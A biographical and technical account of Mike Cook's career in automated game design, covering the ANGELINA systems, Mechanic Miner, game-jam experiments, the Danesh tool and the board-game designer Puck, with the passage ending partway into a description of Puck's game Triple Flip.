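# Mike Cook: a career in automated game design, from Imperial College London to King's College London

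## The PhD at Imperial College London: software that designs games (2010–2013)

Michael Cook, usually called Mike, is a British computer scientist and game designer who builds software that designs videogames. He is a Senior Lecturer in Computer Science at King's College London. His staff page also lists him as deputy head of the Human-Centred Computing Group and leader of the Creativity and Human Development Research Hub.

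His work grew out of an older practice, procedural content generation, the use of software to produce game content, such as levels or weapons, without a designer making each piece. A well-known example is the 2009 platform game *Spelunky*. Its designer, Derek Yu, drew screen-sized templates, which the game joins into levels that always have a path to the exit. Yu designed everything else himself, including the game mechanics, which are the rules and actions that determine what a player can do and what happens as a result.

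Automated game design hands those decisions to software too. In his thesis, *Co-operative Coevolution for Computational Creativity*, Cook (2015) treats it as a separate problem from running several content generators at once, because the parts of a game depend on one another. A level generator can normally design for a fixed set of rules, but software that also invents the rules has no such fixed target. A maze that suits one set of rules can make a game with different rules unwinnable, and a rule about green monsters has no effect in a level without any.

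Cook also placed his work in computational creativity, the study of software that acts creatively or helps people to be creative. For him this meant giving the program more of a designer's responsibilities with each version, hoping that people would come to accept it as a designer in its own right.

In King's College London's *Meet*, a staff profile, Cook recalls that he wanted to be a games journalist and worked as a freelance reporter while studying computing at Imperial College London as a back-up plan. A talk by a PhD student got him thinking about doing research. Then an academic who built AI for creative purposes remarked that he had always wondered whether AI could design videogames. The profile doesn't name the academic, but the description fits Simon Colton, who wrote a painting program called The Painting Fool and became Cook's supervisor. Cook completed his master's degree in 2010.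 According to Imperial College London's *DoC student launches video game that is co-written by "Angelina"*, he and Colton began work that year on ANGELINA, the series of game-designing programs at the centre of the PhD. The name stands for "A Novel Game-Evolving Labrat I've Named ANGELINA", a programmer's joke in which the acronym contains itself. Cook also had a practical reason for choosing games. As he explained in Cook, Sengerova and Trantham (2012), in *What is the reason that you have had ANGELINA make computer games?*, a doctorate has to add something new, and fewer people had tried to automate games than painting or music.

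The thesis is titled *Co-operative Coevolution for Computational Creativity: A Case Study in Videogame Design*. Biographies disagree about when Cook got the degree because the records give several dates. The title page is dated October 2015, while Imperial's repository entry lists May 2015 as the date of issue and October 2016 as the date of the award. Queen Mary University of London's *Mike Cook* dates the PhD to 2015, and SIGGRAPH Asia's *Michael Cook* dates it to 2016. The thesis describes five versions of ANGELINA. The first four date from his years at Imperial, and the fifth, which he built to enter game-making contests, belongs to his next post.

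### ANGELINA1: three populations, one game

An evolutionary program starts with a population of random candidates and scores each with a formula called a fitness function. It keeps and recombines the better ones, makes small random changes to the offspring, and repeats the process. Cooperative coevolution runs several such processes side by side, one for each part of a design, and scores each part by how well it works with the others. Cook, Colton and Gow's *The ANGELINA Videogame Design System, Part I* presents modularity as the attraction of this method, because a researcher can swap one population for another and apply the whole arrangement to a new kind of game.

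ANGELINA1, from 2011, made arcade games on a grid of 20 by 20 tiles, with a grey dot for the player and red, green and blue dots for everything else. It kept separate populations of levels, layouts and rulesets. A level records which tiles are solid, and in the first random batch each tile has a 40% chance of being solid. A layout records where the player starts and where up to fifteen dots of each colour go. A ruleset holds a time limit, a target score, a way of moving for each colour, and between one and four collision rules. Each collision rule has five slots: two objects, an effect on each of them, and a change in the score. For example, "player, blue, nothing, kill, +1" means that touching a blue dot removes it and earns a point, while "player, red, kill, nothing, 0" means that touching a red dot kills the player.

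In each generation, the program scores each candidate partly on its own merits. For a level, it counts the separate islands of wall and the bottleneck tiles that divide one region from another, then compares both counts with targets. If the target is ten islands, a level with eight gets 1 − |8 − 10|/10 = 0.8 on that half of its score. A layout scores well if it has many dots and they are spread out. A ruleset gets zero if it is absurd, for instance if the player can gain points only by dying.

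Rulesets then face a harder test. The program combines each surviving ruleset with the other parts to make a complete game, and plays it in six ways that represent increasing skill or involvement. In the first there is no player at all, in the second the player stands still, in the third it wanders at random, and in the last it heads for points and avoids death. The idea is that in a decent game, playing better should pay. For each step up from one kind of play to the next, the program works out the proportional change in score,

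sp = (score with the better play ÷ score with the weaker play) − 1,

limits the result to the range from −1 to 1, and averages the five steps. If standing still earns 4 points and wandering earns 6, that step contributes 0.5. (The formula has no value when the weaker play scores zero, so the program must handle that case separately.)

The populations affect each other through these combined tests. The program halves the fitness of any ruleset that refers to a colour missing from the fittest layout. Suppose that layout has red and blue dots but no green ones. A ruleset with a rule about green that would otherwise score 0.6 then scores 0.3 and will probably die out. If crossing two layouts produces a new fittest layout with green dots, the same ruleset gets its full 0.6 at the next scoring and has a fair chance of leaving offspring. Levels affect layouts in a similar way. The program checks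 each layout against the fittest level, and a new wall can ruin a layout by covering its dots.

To test whether evolution was necessary, Cook and colleagues generated 100 designs at random and played them by hand. Every one had a conflict between level and layout, 74 had broken rules and 69 had no goal. They accepted three as playable, but only after relaxing the test so that just the player's dot had to be in a legal position. They also ran ANGELINA1 with cooperation switched off. It produced a game whose parts were each respectable by their own measures, but which nobody could play because dots sat inside walls and some rules could never fire. With cooperation on, it produced a "steady hand" game in which touching a red dot earns a point and moves the player to a random spot, and touching a wall kills the player. That comparison uses one chosen game from each setting, so it illustrates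 how cooperation works but doesn't measure its effect. Cook estimated that about a third of ANGELINA1's games were good enough to show to people.

### Power-ups, headlines and who drew the pictures

ANGELINA2 moved to Metroidvania games, in which the player explores a large map and opens up new parts of it by collecting abilities. It evolved a population of power-ups instead of rulesets. Each power-up changes one of three variables: the height of the player's jump, the strength of gravity, or a number that decides which tiles are solid (which is how the game unlocks doors). Evolution chooses the variable, its new value and the power-up's location. The fitness function for levels works out every order in which a player could collect the power-ups. For each order, it subtracts the share of the map within reach at the start from the share within reach at the end, and then it averages the results.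 This rewards levels where the player can reach little of the map at first and much of it by the end.

In early 2012 the magazine *New Scientist* commissioned a game from the system, *Space Station Invaders*. Cook uses one of its levels as an example of cooperation. The first power-up raises the player's jump from 100 to 184, which leaves the player just short of the upper platforms. To reach them, the player has to explore further and find a second power-up, which lowers gravity. A slightly stronger first jump, or a slightly higher ledge to jump from, might have let the player skip part of the level. This design came from scoring the two populations together and was not present in either one.

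There is only weak evidence that players prefer the games that score higher. After a pilot with 180 people, Cook invited 35 of them back to rank three ANGELINA2 games with fitness scores of 436, 310 and 183. The top-scoring game came first in 49% of the rankings, against roughly 25% for each of the others, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.15). The published table also adds up to 39 rankings, although there were 35 players. Many participants said that the games were too alike, and in the pilot people had praised or criticised things the program did not design, such as the controls.

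The press had the same trouble telling the program's work from Cook's. Engadget's *AI system programs a game with a suspicious theme* (2012) described the system's games as "clever, complex, slightly sadistic", though it mentioned that Cook had supplied the graphics and sound. Cook was uncomfortable with the coverage. "The screenshots make it look very clever, but I did all that art," he told Pope that year in *Games by Angelina*, an interview for Imperial's student newspaper. The program's output used stock pictures, and Cook added most of the visual touches afterwards.

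The same publicity drew a more substantial objection from Mark Nelson, a researcher at the IT University of Copenhagen. Cook had suggested that a developer who had invented a new power-up might ask ANGELINA for a level that teaches players to use it. Nelson replied, in coverage carried by Kotaku Australia, that designers would then need to be able to change the system's criteria for a good game, and would find games at the push of a button annoying. Cook conceded to Pope that his talk of collaboration had invited this objection. He said that tools need transparency, but that ANGELINA was meant to work alone and was not a tool. He kept to this position in his thesis, which reports no tests of how well a person can steer the program, because steering ran against his aim. The position is consistent, but it doesn't answer Nelson's point about tools.

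Cook addressed the art problem with ANGELINA3, which finds its own pictures and sounds. Before evolution starts, the program picks a story from the *Guardian* website, favouring people and topics that are new to its records. It checks names against Wikipedia to find public figures, searches Twitter for phrases of the form "so-and-so is…", and rates the words that follow using a word list scored from −5 (very negative) to 5 (very positive). The rating guides the image search, so a well-liked politician gets smiling photographs and an unpopular one gets angry ones. The program takes sound effects from an online library and chooses music based on the article's mood. For a title, it puts a word from the story into a rhyming film name or saying. A new population then evolves positions for the pictures and sounds, and positions the player can reach score higher.

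One resulting game was *Hot NATO*, made on 20 May 2012 from a report on Barack Obama and the Afghan president Hamid Karzai, with a cheerful Obama and a fierce Karzai. Cook writes in *Michael Cook*, a profile for a science outreach site, that he was starting his days at this time in a coffee shop, where he downloaded the previous night's games and tried to guess what news they were about. The theming relied only on word matching. Tweets saying that Rupert Murdoch "is responsible for" something counted in his favour because "responsible" is a positive word, and a report on the conviction of a child-abuse gang became a game with a lullaby and a punning title that Cook calls slightly distasteful. The news did not affect the gameplay, and levels and power-ups evolved much as they had in ANGELINA2.

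### Mechanic Miner

There remained the mechanics. Up to this point Cook had supplied the rules, and ANGELINA put them together "like a jigsaw", as he told Heaven, in *An AI that cannibalizes code to create its own video games*; he had never been very happy with that. ANGELINA4, the version of late 2012, contains a module called Mechanic Miner that looks for mechanics in the code of a game. (He returned to the idea years later with a system called Pixie.)

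Mechanic Miner relies on reflection, a programming technique that lets a running program inspect and alter its own workings. It lists the variables it can access in a simple platform game that Cook wrote, picks one, and pairs it with a reversible operation such as doubling, adding a number or flipping the sign. The player presses a button to apply the operation and presses it again to undo it. If the operation doubles the jump variable, for example, the player can switch a high jump on and off.

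Most such changes are useless, and some crash the game, so the program needs a test that works for mechanics nobody has seen before. Cook gave it a small level that the player cannot finish by running and jumping. The program works through combinations of button presses, saves the situations they lead to, and drops any that nearly repeat an earlier one. Then it adds the new button and searches again. A mechanic that gets the player to the exit scores 1, and any other scores the fraction of the level it opens up. Cook acknowledges that this favours movement mechanics over, say, ones that make precise changes to the scenery.

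To design levels, ANGELINA4 reverses the test, holding the mechanic fixed and varying the level. A level scores zero if the player can finish it without the mechanic, or cannot finish it even with it. The system scores the remaining levels on the length of the route, the number of actions, and how often the solution uses the mechanic. The searches for mechanics and levels run one after the other, so this version relies less on cooperative coevolution than its predecessors did. Mechanic Miner changes the values of variables inside Cook's own template, although Imperial College London described the system as learning and borrowing code from existing games.

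Even so, the program found things Cook had not foreseen. One mechanic made the player bounce, using an elasticity function in Flixel, a free game library. Cook had used Flixel for over two years without knowing the function existed. He thought it was a poor mechanic, because players had to stand still while they built up enough momentum to move on. ANGELINA "has no concept of boredom", he told Martin (2013), in *ANGELINA*. Another mechanic shifted the player 70 pixels sideways. It seemed no help with climbing, yet the program kept producing levels with the exit at the top of a cliff and listing solutions for them. When Cook traced the button presses, he found a bug in his own code. The shift could put the player inside a wall, where the game treated the surrounding tiles as floor, so the player could keep jumping until they reached the top. An exhaustive search of button presses will find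 such a route if one exists, whether or not the designer intended it.

### *A Puzzling Present* and its players

Cook released the results in December 2012 as *A Puzzling Present*, a free game for Android phones and desktop computers. Smith's *AI computer program develops free downloadable game for Christmas* describes Santa Claus as stuck inside a Christmas present, where he has to collect gifts across 30 levels full of deadly holly. The game has three worlds of ten levels, one each for inverted gravity, high jump and bounce. ANGELINA4 generated the mechanics and the levels, and Cook chose which levels to include and built the game around them. By the time of his thesis, people had downloaded the game more than 15,000 times.

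Cook also used the game as an experiment. He logged every button press and, on first launch, asked players whether they would rate each level they finished for fun and difficulty on scales from 1 to 4; 60.7% agreed. He recorded 75,614 play sessions on 5,933 devices, and players who had agreed answered at least one question in 92.3% of their sessions. The game shuffled the worlds, and the levels within each world, so that tiredness or practice would not favour particular levels. Each world had two levels from a baseline setting of the level generator and two from each of four variants.

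| What the generator favoured | Mean fun (1–4) | Mean difficulty (1–4) |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1.96 | 1.30 |
| Faster reactions | 2.01 | 1.51 |
| Longer path to the exit | 1.95 | 1.20 |
| More use of the mechanic | 2.03 | 1.60 |
| More actions in the solution | 2.06 | 1.66 |

The settings changed the difficulty, mostly in the expected direction. The exception was levels with longer paths, which players found easier than the baseline, so extra distance alone did not make a puzzle harder. The settings had little effect on fun. With this many ratings, even small differences are statistically significant, but the average fun ratings for the most and least enjoyable settings were only about a tenth of a point apart, and every average was below the middle of the scale.

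Harder levels also tended to be more fun (a rank correlation of 0.56, p = 0.002). Cook's explanation is that the game was too easy, with an average difficulty of 1.45, so players welcomed any challenge. That seems plausible, and if so, the correlation might vanish or reverse in a harder game.

Between 2,151 and 2,259 players finished each world, with no sign that any one mechanic drove people away. Far fewer finished the whole game; by the thirtieth level, the number still playing was about a third of those who had completed a first world. Cook does not present the ratings as proof of quality. His players had chosen to download a puzzle game, and they had no human-designed levels for comparison, so the ratings don't measure how far ANGELINA4 was from a human designer.

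## Goldsmiths and Falmouth: game jams, a community and a new plan (2013–2018)

Cook's next version of ANGELINA competed directly with human designers in a public contest. By then he had a research post in the Computational Creativity Group at Goldsmiths, University of London, where he finished his thesis and kept writing papers with Colton and Jeremy Gow. By 2016 he had moved to Falmouth University in Cornwall, where he worked in the MetaMakers Institute, part of the Games Academy. His publication list from that time gives his title as Senior Research Fellow. Colton had positions at both universities and Gow stayed at Goldsmiths, but the three continued to work together.

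### From a theme to a 3D maze

A game jam is an event at which people make games on a theme within a short time limit. Cook wanted ANGELINA5 to enter one because he suspected that press coverage had taught people to see the program as a curiosity, and new designers often get their games noticed by entering jams. To take part, the program had to be able to make a game from any word or phrase the organisers chose as the theme.

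Cook, Colton and Gow describe how it did this in *Automating Game Design In Three Dimensions*. ANGELINA5 runs inside Unity, a popular software package for making games, and begins by reducing the theme to one word. The researchers had gone through 150 jam themes by hand and found that the more specific words, particularly nouns, usually carried the meaning, so the program keeps only the rarest noun. (The thesis describes a variant that picks at random among words of middling frequency.) The program then looks up about thirty associated words. "Secret", for example, leads to "spy" and "mystery". It uses these words to search free online libraries for fonts, 3D models and sound effects. It picks wall and floor textures from a stock of 622, based on their folder names and on labels its Twitter followers suggested.

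Choosing the music takes more steps. A research tool called Metaphor Magnet, which mines common English phrases, supplies a feeling that people associate with the theme word. Another tool compares that feeling with the twenty or so moods in a music library and picks the closest. For one game, the program found that people feel "charmed" by founders, but chose "unnerving" music. Such odd matches can happen because the comparison tool treats words as similar if they tend to occur near each other, as opposites often do. Cook noticed that players generally took any connection, even a contrary one, as a sign that the program understood the theme.

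The design itself again comes from cooperative coevolution. Four populations of 40 candidates evolve for 50 generations, covering the floor plan, the look and sound of each zone, the positions of objects, and the rules. A floor plan joins hand-made tiles. Its score is 0.8 times the share of the map in the largest connected area, plus 0.2 times a measure of how close the map comes to being 30% floor. Cook wanted to avoid one big open space, but the published formula hardly discourages it, since a map that is all floor scores 0.53, higher than the 0.44 for a connected map with exactly 30% floor.

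A ruleset gives each of two kinds of object between one and three ready-made behaviours, from a stock of six that includes chasing, roaming and killing on contact. Its score is

fitness = 0.25 × (player can score) + 0.25 × (player can die) + 0.5 × (share of behaviours that fire in a test run),

where the first two terms are 1 for yes and 0 for no. If the player can die but not score, and three of the four behaviours fire, the ruleset gets 0.25 + 0.375 = 0.625. In the test run, a simple automatic player heads for the exit, picking up points and dodging killers on the way. Every finished game has the same main goal, which is to walk through a maze to the exit. The theme changes what the player sees and hears but has no influence on the rules.

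### Two entries in Ludum Dare

Ludum Dare was then an online game jam held three times a year. ANGELINA5 entered the 72-hour track, which allowed ready-made art and sound. After each jam, entrants spent about three weeks rating one another's games from 1 to 5 in eight categories. Cook submitted two games in December 2013, and as far as he knew, no software had entered a game jam before.

*To That Sect* openly credited the program. It came with a commentary the program had written and a note in which Cook explained the research and asked people to rate the game as they would any other. The player crosses a maze, can collect floating ships, and must avoid wizard-like figures. *Stretch Bouquet Point* was anonymous, and Cook edited its commentary to hide the fact that a program had written it. In this game, the player must avoid wandering women labelled "daughters". Cook had decided in advance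 to credit the program on the first game it produced, so he didn't pick the better one.

The track had 780 submissions. The table gives each game's rank, where the organisers' figures allow, and the percentage of entries it beat. It also includes the two games Cook entered in 2014, both openly credited to ANGELINA.

| Category | *To That Sect* (credited) | *Stretch Bouquet Point* (anonymous) | *Jet Force Gemini* (April 2014) | *Cut and Upside* (August 2014) |
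|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 500 (36%) | 551 (29%) | 29% | 27% |
| Fun | 515 (34%) | 543 (30%) | 26% | 27% |
| Audio | 211 (73%) | 444 (43%) | 74% | 79% |
| Graphics | 441 (43%) | 520 (33%) | 36% | 30% |
| Mood | 180 (77%) | 479 (39%) | 81% | – |
| Innovation | 282 (64%) | 525 (33%) | 59% | – |
| Theme | 533 (32%) | 545 (30%) | 26% | – |
| Humour | 403 (48%) | 318 (59%) | 51% | – |

The credited game did better in everything except humour, and its comments were more positive. By Cook's count, 18 of the 33 were entirely positive, 14 were mixed and none was entirely negative. The anonymous game had 21 comments, of which two were entirely positive and four entirely negative. Most of the rest came from bemused players, one of whom wrote, "This was certainly an experience." Another player guessed that the game was a control, hours before the results came out.

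Cook, Colton and Gow, in *The ANGELINA Videogame Design System, Part II*, which calls the program ANGELINA4, interpret the gap as evidence that reviewers favour game-designing software. Such a bias may well exist, but comparing two different games can't establish it. *Stretch Bouquet Point* opens with very loud chanting, and Cook thinks its strange audio explains why it won on humour. The chanting could also have lowered its rank in audio and mood, where two of the three largest gaps occur. Besides the credit, the credited game came with a fuller commentary and Cook's request for fair treatment. The organisers didn't release individual ratings, so nobody can tell whether 50 places in the ranking reflect a large or tiny difference in scores.

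The innovation rankings most strongly suggest that reviewers were rating the program along with the game. Both games are simple mazes built in the same way, and Cook considers neither of them innovative, yet they finished 243 places apart. Comments on *To That Sect* praised the software as innovative. A proper test would need many games, with a random half credited to ANGELINA. Cook acknowledges that swapping the labels on his two games might have changed the responses. He thought he could hardly repeat the anonymous test once word had spread that ANGELINA was taking part.

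He expected the bias to fade as people got used to the program, and *Jet Force Gemini* did fall overall to the same level as the anonymous game. Two of its 28 comments were entirely negative. But it was entered in a different jam, against different games and with no anonymous entry alongside it. The thesis is also inconsistent about whether the program had changed in the meantime. One passage says it had not, and another mentions small improvements to theme parsing and level design. The August result is even weaker because four categories had no result. Entrants who rate other people's games get more ratings in return, and Cook had little time to do so that month.

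The credited games kept scoring well for audio and mood. Cook argues that this reflects ANGELINA's skill in choosing sounds, because the graphics also came from libraries of human work but scored much lower. That is possible, but the free music may have been better than the free 3D models.

Cook would have been happy to show people 80% of a sample of 30 games from this version, up from 60% for ANGELINA3. This seems to have been a modest standard, because none of the four jam entries beat more than 36% of the field overall. Still, *To That Sect* went on show at a New York gallery in August 2014, in an exhibition that named Cook as the artist. Some reviewers of the later entries complained that they saw nothing new. Cook concluded that players had come to expect ANGELINA to improve, as people who enter jams repeatedly tend to do.

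### A woman's name and the limits of rules

The attention also made the program's name a problem. In February 2014 the website Dazed Digital included ANGELINA in a list of ten women reshaping technology, alongside female academics and artists. Cook thought the place should have gone to a person. The name had begun as a joke, and he admitted he struggled to stop calling the program "she". He wrote that it made him uncomfortable when ANGELINA gained recognition for "a humanity that it lacks and can never possess".

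After hearing Cook tell a conference how hard it was to get ANGELINA recognised as a legitimate game designer, Amanda Phillips, a researcher on videogames and social justice, pointed out that women in the industry were struggling for the same recognition. She and Cook then wrote *Feminism and procedural content generation* (2016) with Gillian Smith, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, and Tanya Short of the studio Kitfox Games. They accept that the program's struggle could look like a mockery of what those women go through. They also observe that amateurish programs such as ANGELINA and the early chatbot ELIZA have women's names, while admired ones such as the Director, which adjusts the action in the game *Left 4 Dead*, have neutral names. A handful of examples can't establish a general pattern. They also offer a more hopeful reading, in which players who learn to value ANGELINA's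 rough, odd games become more open to human designers whom the industry shuts out.

Cook welcomed the discussion and avoided feminine pronouns for the program, but he kept its name, so everyone who came across it still saw a woman's name.

In the same article, Phillips and colleagues also criticise *A Rogue Dream*, a program Cook made for a seven-day contest in 2013. Players complete the sentence "Last night, I dreamt I was a…", and the program puts their answer into the start of a question on Google. It then uses the search engine's suggested endings as the content of the game. A player who types "doctor" might carry a white coat and fight pharmacists. In testing, the program also produced racist and sexist games, including one with a man as the hero, women as the enemies and rape as a special ability. Phillips and colleagues blame the method, which treats popular searches as knowledge about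 the world. Filtering out offensive words afterwards would leave that assumption in place. They also hold human designers responsible for their software's output until the software can judge it.

This argument depends on an idea that Cook and Smith had already set out with Bidarra and others. *Procedural Content Generation and Formal Design* proposes that every content generator contains a theory of game design, whether or not its programmer meant to write one. ANGELINA5's theory is easy to see in its formula for rulesets, which rewards games where the player can score and can die.

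Cook and Smith (2015), in *Formalizing Non-Formalism*, objected to this kind of theory. They argued that research on automated game design had concentrated on rules, objectives and obstacles, and needed a broader understanding of what games are. They used the term "secret box" for a class of games that existing systems could not handle, and sketched an ANGELINA 6 that would begin to address them. Electron Dance's *angelina and the secret box* describes a similar worry from outside the field, that ANGELINA would make narrow games that only appeared to prove that rules matter most. The Ludum Dare ratings lend the argument some support, since *To That Sect* did best in mood and audio, which its ruleset formula ignores, and ranked in the bottom 40% for fun.

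### PROCJAM and Danesh

Cook also set up his own jam, PROCJAM, the procedural generation jam, in which people make software that generates something. His 2015 report on the first one is titled *Make Something That Makes Something*. The credits in PROCJAM's magazine list Cook and Azalea Raad, who had also worked on the Mechanic Miner paper, as organisers. The listed speakers include Tanya Short and Mark Nelson, the researcher who had criticised Cook's talk of collaboration in 2012. Phillips and colleagues cite the first jam's high participation and strong press coverage as a sign of interest among hobbyists and independent developers.

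Many of those people could write a generator but had trouble controlling it. Changing one number in the code might alter every level it makes, and looking at a few samples doesn't reveal how. In 2016 Cook, Gow and Colton introduced Danesh, a free Unity add-on that helps with this. It was a departure for Cook, because two years earlier the three of them had described the goal of automated game design as a system that "does not help anyone, nor need anyone to help it".

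Cook, Gow and Colton (2016) explain how Danesh works. A developer labels the code that generates content, the settings that may change, and one or more metrics, which score each result from 0 to 1. For a cave level, "density" could be the share of tiles that are solid and "openness" the share with no solid neighbours. Danesh then generates 2,000 levels and plots them on a chart with one metric on each axis, where brighter spots mean more levels. Gillian Smith and Jim Whitehead devised this technique, called expressive range analysis, in 2010. Danesh can also vary the settings at random as it generates levels. If the levels then spread into new areas of the chart, the developer knows that other settings could produce kinds of levels that the current ones don't.

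To reach one of those areas, the developer enters target values and Danesh searches for settings that produce them. For each candidate, it generates a batch of levels, averages each metric, and measures how far each average is from its target. With targets of 0.5 for both openness and density, settings that average 0.46 and 0.58 miss by 0.04 and 0.08, a mean gap of 0.06.

The team compared four ways of searching, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Hill climbing, which makes small changes and keeps the improvements, scored 0.957 with one target and 0.940 with two, and took 70 seconds each time. An evolutionary search, like ANGELINA's, scored 0.914 and 0.938 but took about 230 and 408 seconds. Even random guessing scored 0.905 and 0.924 in about 90 seconds. Searching a systematic grid of settings scored highest with two targets, at 0.948. The differences in score are small and come from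 a few runs, so the results are better evidence about speed than about quality. The team made hill climbing the default.

Danesh gave people the kind of control Nelson had asked for, but over their own generators rather than ANGELINA. Users of the 2016 version still had to write their own metrics, which the paper calls the most complex part of using the tool, and the team had not yet tested it with users. *Danesh* (Cook, Gow and colleagues, 2021), a later paper that Smith co-wrote, reflects on using the tool in teaching.

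### Continuous design

By 2017 Cook had decided that the way ANGELINA worked was holding it back. Every version had started from a theme or some settings, run for a few hours, produced a game and stopped. In *A Vision for Continuous Automated Game Design* (Cook, 2017), he complains that it kept very little between runs, apart from some cultural facts and labels for its artwork, so its hundredth game was much like its first. The public saw only the finished games and the commentaries, so they couldn't watch a project change direction and grow, which is part of why people follow human designers.

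He also addressed the objection, which he said people regularly made, that ANGELINA had inherited much of its knowledge from him. ANGELINA1, for instance, could use the rule "this character chases the player" and test whether it suited a game, but it could not take the rule apart, change it or invent a related one, because Cook had supplied it as a single block. At the other extreme, Mechanic Miner had worked directly on the code, but it was too slow for trying out whole games.

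Cook proposed to solve both problems with continuous design, in which the software runs all the time and moves between activities, storing what it finds for later use. It might abandon a game, work on something else, and return weeks later with a way to fix it. Finished games would be a by-product. He hoped ANGELINA would spend weeks on a game, post its progress on social media, and perhaps broadcast its work live.

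The plan relied on a new way of writing each rule, as a trigger and a list of effects. In one example, when the player's piece overlaps an enemy, the game destroys the enemy, plays a punching sound and adds a point to the score. ANGELINA could build such a rule from its parts, test it, and store it in a catalogue for quick reuse in other games. This would partly meet the objection about inherited knowledge, since ANGELINA would have built some of the rules itself. Cook still intended to fill the catalogue with well-known mechanics at the start.

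He proposed three activities, at very different stages of completion:

- **Level design** was the most advanced. An evolutionary process places simple shapes, with a slight preference for symmetry that came from interviews with the puzzle designer Alan Hazelden. Automatic players then test the levels using Monte Carlo tree search, a method that tries out many sequences of moves and explores the promising ones further. They get no advance knowledge of the rules.
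- **Ruleset design** would combine rules from the catalogue and try them in very simple rooms, to see which triggers fire and whether the game ever ends.
- **Mechanic invention** was the least developed. It would extend Mechanic Miner's test to goals other than reaching an exit.

Only level design had produced results. Cook demonstrated it with *Before Venturing Forth*, a small dungeon game that he had mostly designed himself, with levels by ANGELINA. The program had no limit on the number of adventurers it could place, so it made levels with several. The player wins by getting at least one of them out alive, and often has to sacrifice some to save the rest. Cook liked this result but called it serendipitous, because the program could not recognise what was interesting about it. The program also had no other working activity to switch to, so the continuous part of the plan remained untested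 until Cook built ANGELINA's successor, Puck.

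## Queen Mary University of London: a fellowship and the game designer Puck (2018–2022)

Cook built Puck on a Royal Academy of Engineering fellowship, which he won in 2018 and held at Queen Mary University of London. The scheme gives early-career academics five years of funding for basic research and a mentor from among the Academy's Fellows, according to the Academy's *Academy supports engineering excellence through nine research fellowships*. Cook's project was called "Automated Game Design: Next-Generation Creative AI for Games". The university describes its aim as applying automated game design to "industry-scale game development". The Academy wrote in *Research Fellowships 2018* that Cook would also study how AI systems can explain themselves to the creative workers who use them.

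Cook told King's College London that the award was his proudest career moment and "lifechanging", because he hadn't been sure anyone would want to fund this kind of research. The fellowship also let him follow ideas simply because they interested him. In *Optimists at Heart*, Cook (2022) admits that his first paper on ANGELINA promised to lighten developers' workload without evidence that it would, and that he had written some later papers mainly to strengthen his job applications.

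Puck ended up far from industry scale. It makes small board games and puzzles, and is slow on purpose. When Cook tried to write his first paper about it, he found the work so hard to justify in the usual terms that he held the paper back from a conference. He then examined the reasons other researchers gave for their work in every AI paper from the same conference in 2021. Saving developers time or money was a very common reason, yet he had never seen a game AI paper that showed automation doing either.

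### How Puck builds and chooses games

In *Puck*, Cook (2022) describes games on a grid of up to 8 by 8 squares, where each square is empty or holds one piece. Because there are at most 64 squares, the program can record the positions of all pieces of one type in a single number with 64 binary digits, one for each square. Draughts needs three of these numbers, one for white pieces, one for black pieces and one for all pieces together.

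The rules come from 25 modules that Cook supplied. A module runs when one of 11 events occurs, such as the start of a turn or the destruction of a piece. One might place a piece wherever the player taps the board. Some modules do little by themselves. One marks any row of three or more pieces, which matters only if another module removes the marked pieces or awards points for them. Puck starts without information about which modules work well together.

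Puck uses the trigger-and-effect scheme from Cook's 2017 plan for continuous design, but its modules are still ready-made. The objection that ANGELINA's knowledge came from Cook therefore applies to Puck too. Cook hoped that Puck would eventually make its own modules.

Cook calls Puck's activities "moods". The released version has two: inventing a game and playing it once, and testing a promising game in depth. (An experimental third mood looks for games that a player can win by repeating a few actions.) Puck chooses what to do next by working down a short list:

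1. If it has made fewer than thirty games, it makes another.
2. If any game in the top 10% by score has had only one playing, it tests that game in depth.
3. If it has never mutated some game in the top 15%, it makes a new game by mutation.
4. Otherwise, it makes a new game from scratch.

With 200 games stored, for instance, Puck would finish testing the top 20 before it mutated any of the top 30. A game made from scratch is equally likely to be for one player or two, and must include a way to win and at least one rule that lets the player act.

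Puck mutates a game by copying it, with a 2.5% chance of adding a module, removing one, or changing a feature such as the board size. If that means a separate 2.5% chance for each kind of change, about 93% of copies would be identical. Puck therefore checks each copy against every game it has ever made and tries again if it finds a match. After a fixed number of failures, it makes a game from scratch. It never deletes a game, so a low-scoring design can score higher later if Cook improves the scoring.

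Puck runs continuously and moves between activities, as Cook had proposed, but its two moods and four fixed rules leave it few choices. Cook wanted viewers to see those choices as purposeful, and accepted that this would require a wider range of activities.

### Playing games to test them

Puck tests its designs by playing them with Monte Carlo tree search, which Cook had already used to test ANGELINA's levels. The method needs the rules of a game but no knowledge of strategy. To choose a move, the program simulates play from the current position many times. Each time, it follows a line of moves it has tried before, adds a new move, and then plays a set number of random moves. It adds the outcome to the record of every move in that line. After the last simulation, it plays the move with the strongest record.

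While following a line, the program has to balance moves that have done well against moves it has barely tried. The usual formula picks the move with the highest value of

average result + C × √(ln N ÷ n),

where N is the number of times the program has reached the position, n is the number of times it has tried the move, and C sets the weight on exploration. Suppose that N is 100, and that one move has averaged 0.7 over 60 tries while another has averaged 0.5 over 10. With C at 1, the values are 0.98 and 1.18, so the program explores the neglected move. With C at 0.2 they are 0.76 and 0.64, and it stays with the proven one. Cook uses a low C for games between players that involve no chance, and a high C for one-player games with chance and scoring. Choosing the right value automatically for an unfamiliar game was still an unsolved problem.

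A player's strength depends on how often and how far it looks ahead. Puck's weak player looks ahead 500 times per move, playing up to 10 random moves each time. The middling player looks ahead 2,000 times, with up to 20 random moves each time, and the strong player 4,000 times, with up to 30. Puck also has a random player, which chooses only from moves that affect the game.

A new design gets one game at the middling level, lasting up to twice as many turns as the board has squares. This catches many designs in which the game never ends or players can't influence it. In the in-depth test, the random, weak and strong players each play a one-player design five times. A two-player design gets 25 games: five for each type of player against its equal, five of random against weak, and five of weak against strong. Puck then calculates its metrics.

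| Metric | What it rewards |
|---|---|
| First-player advantage | Equal players win about equally often, whoever starts, and stronger players beat weaker ones |
| Skill advantage, two players | The stronger player wins a large share of the unequal matches |
| Skill advantage, one player | Better players get better results, up to a cap, because scores in some games grow exponentially |
| Unique states | Play produces many different board positions, up to 75% of a theoretical maximum |
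| Progress | Someone scores or wins in many of the games |

Like ANGELINA1's tests, the skill metrics are based on the idea that better play should lead to better results. The scores are rough because Puck plays so few games. Even in a perfectly fair two-player game with no draws, one side would win at least 10 of the 15 equal matches about 30% of the time.

### Triple Flip

Cook's best example is Triple Flip, a two-player game that Puck designed in 2022, played on a 6 by 6 board. On each turn, a player either places a piece of their own colour or flips any piece on the board. Green pieces belong to player 1, orange pieces to player 2 and pink pieces to neither. Flipping turns green to orange, orange to pink, and pink back to green. The first player with four in a row of their colour wins.

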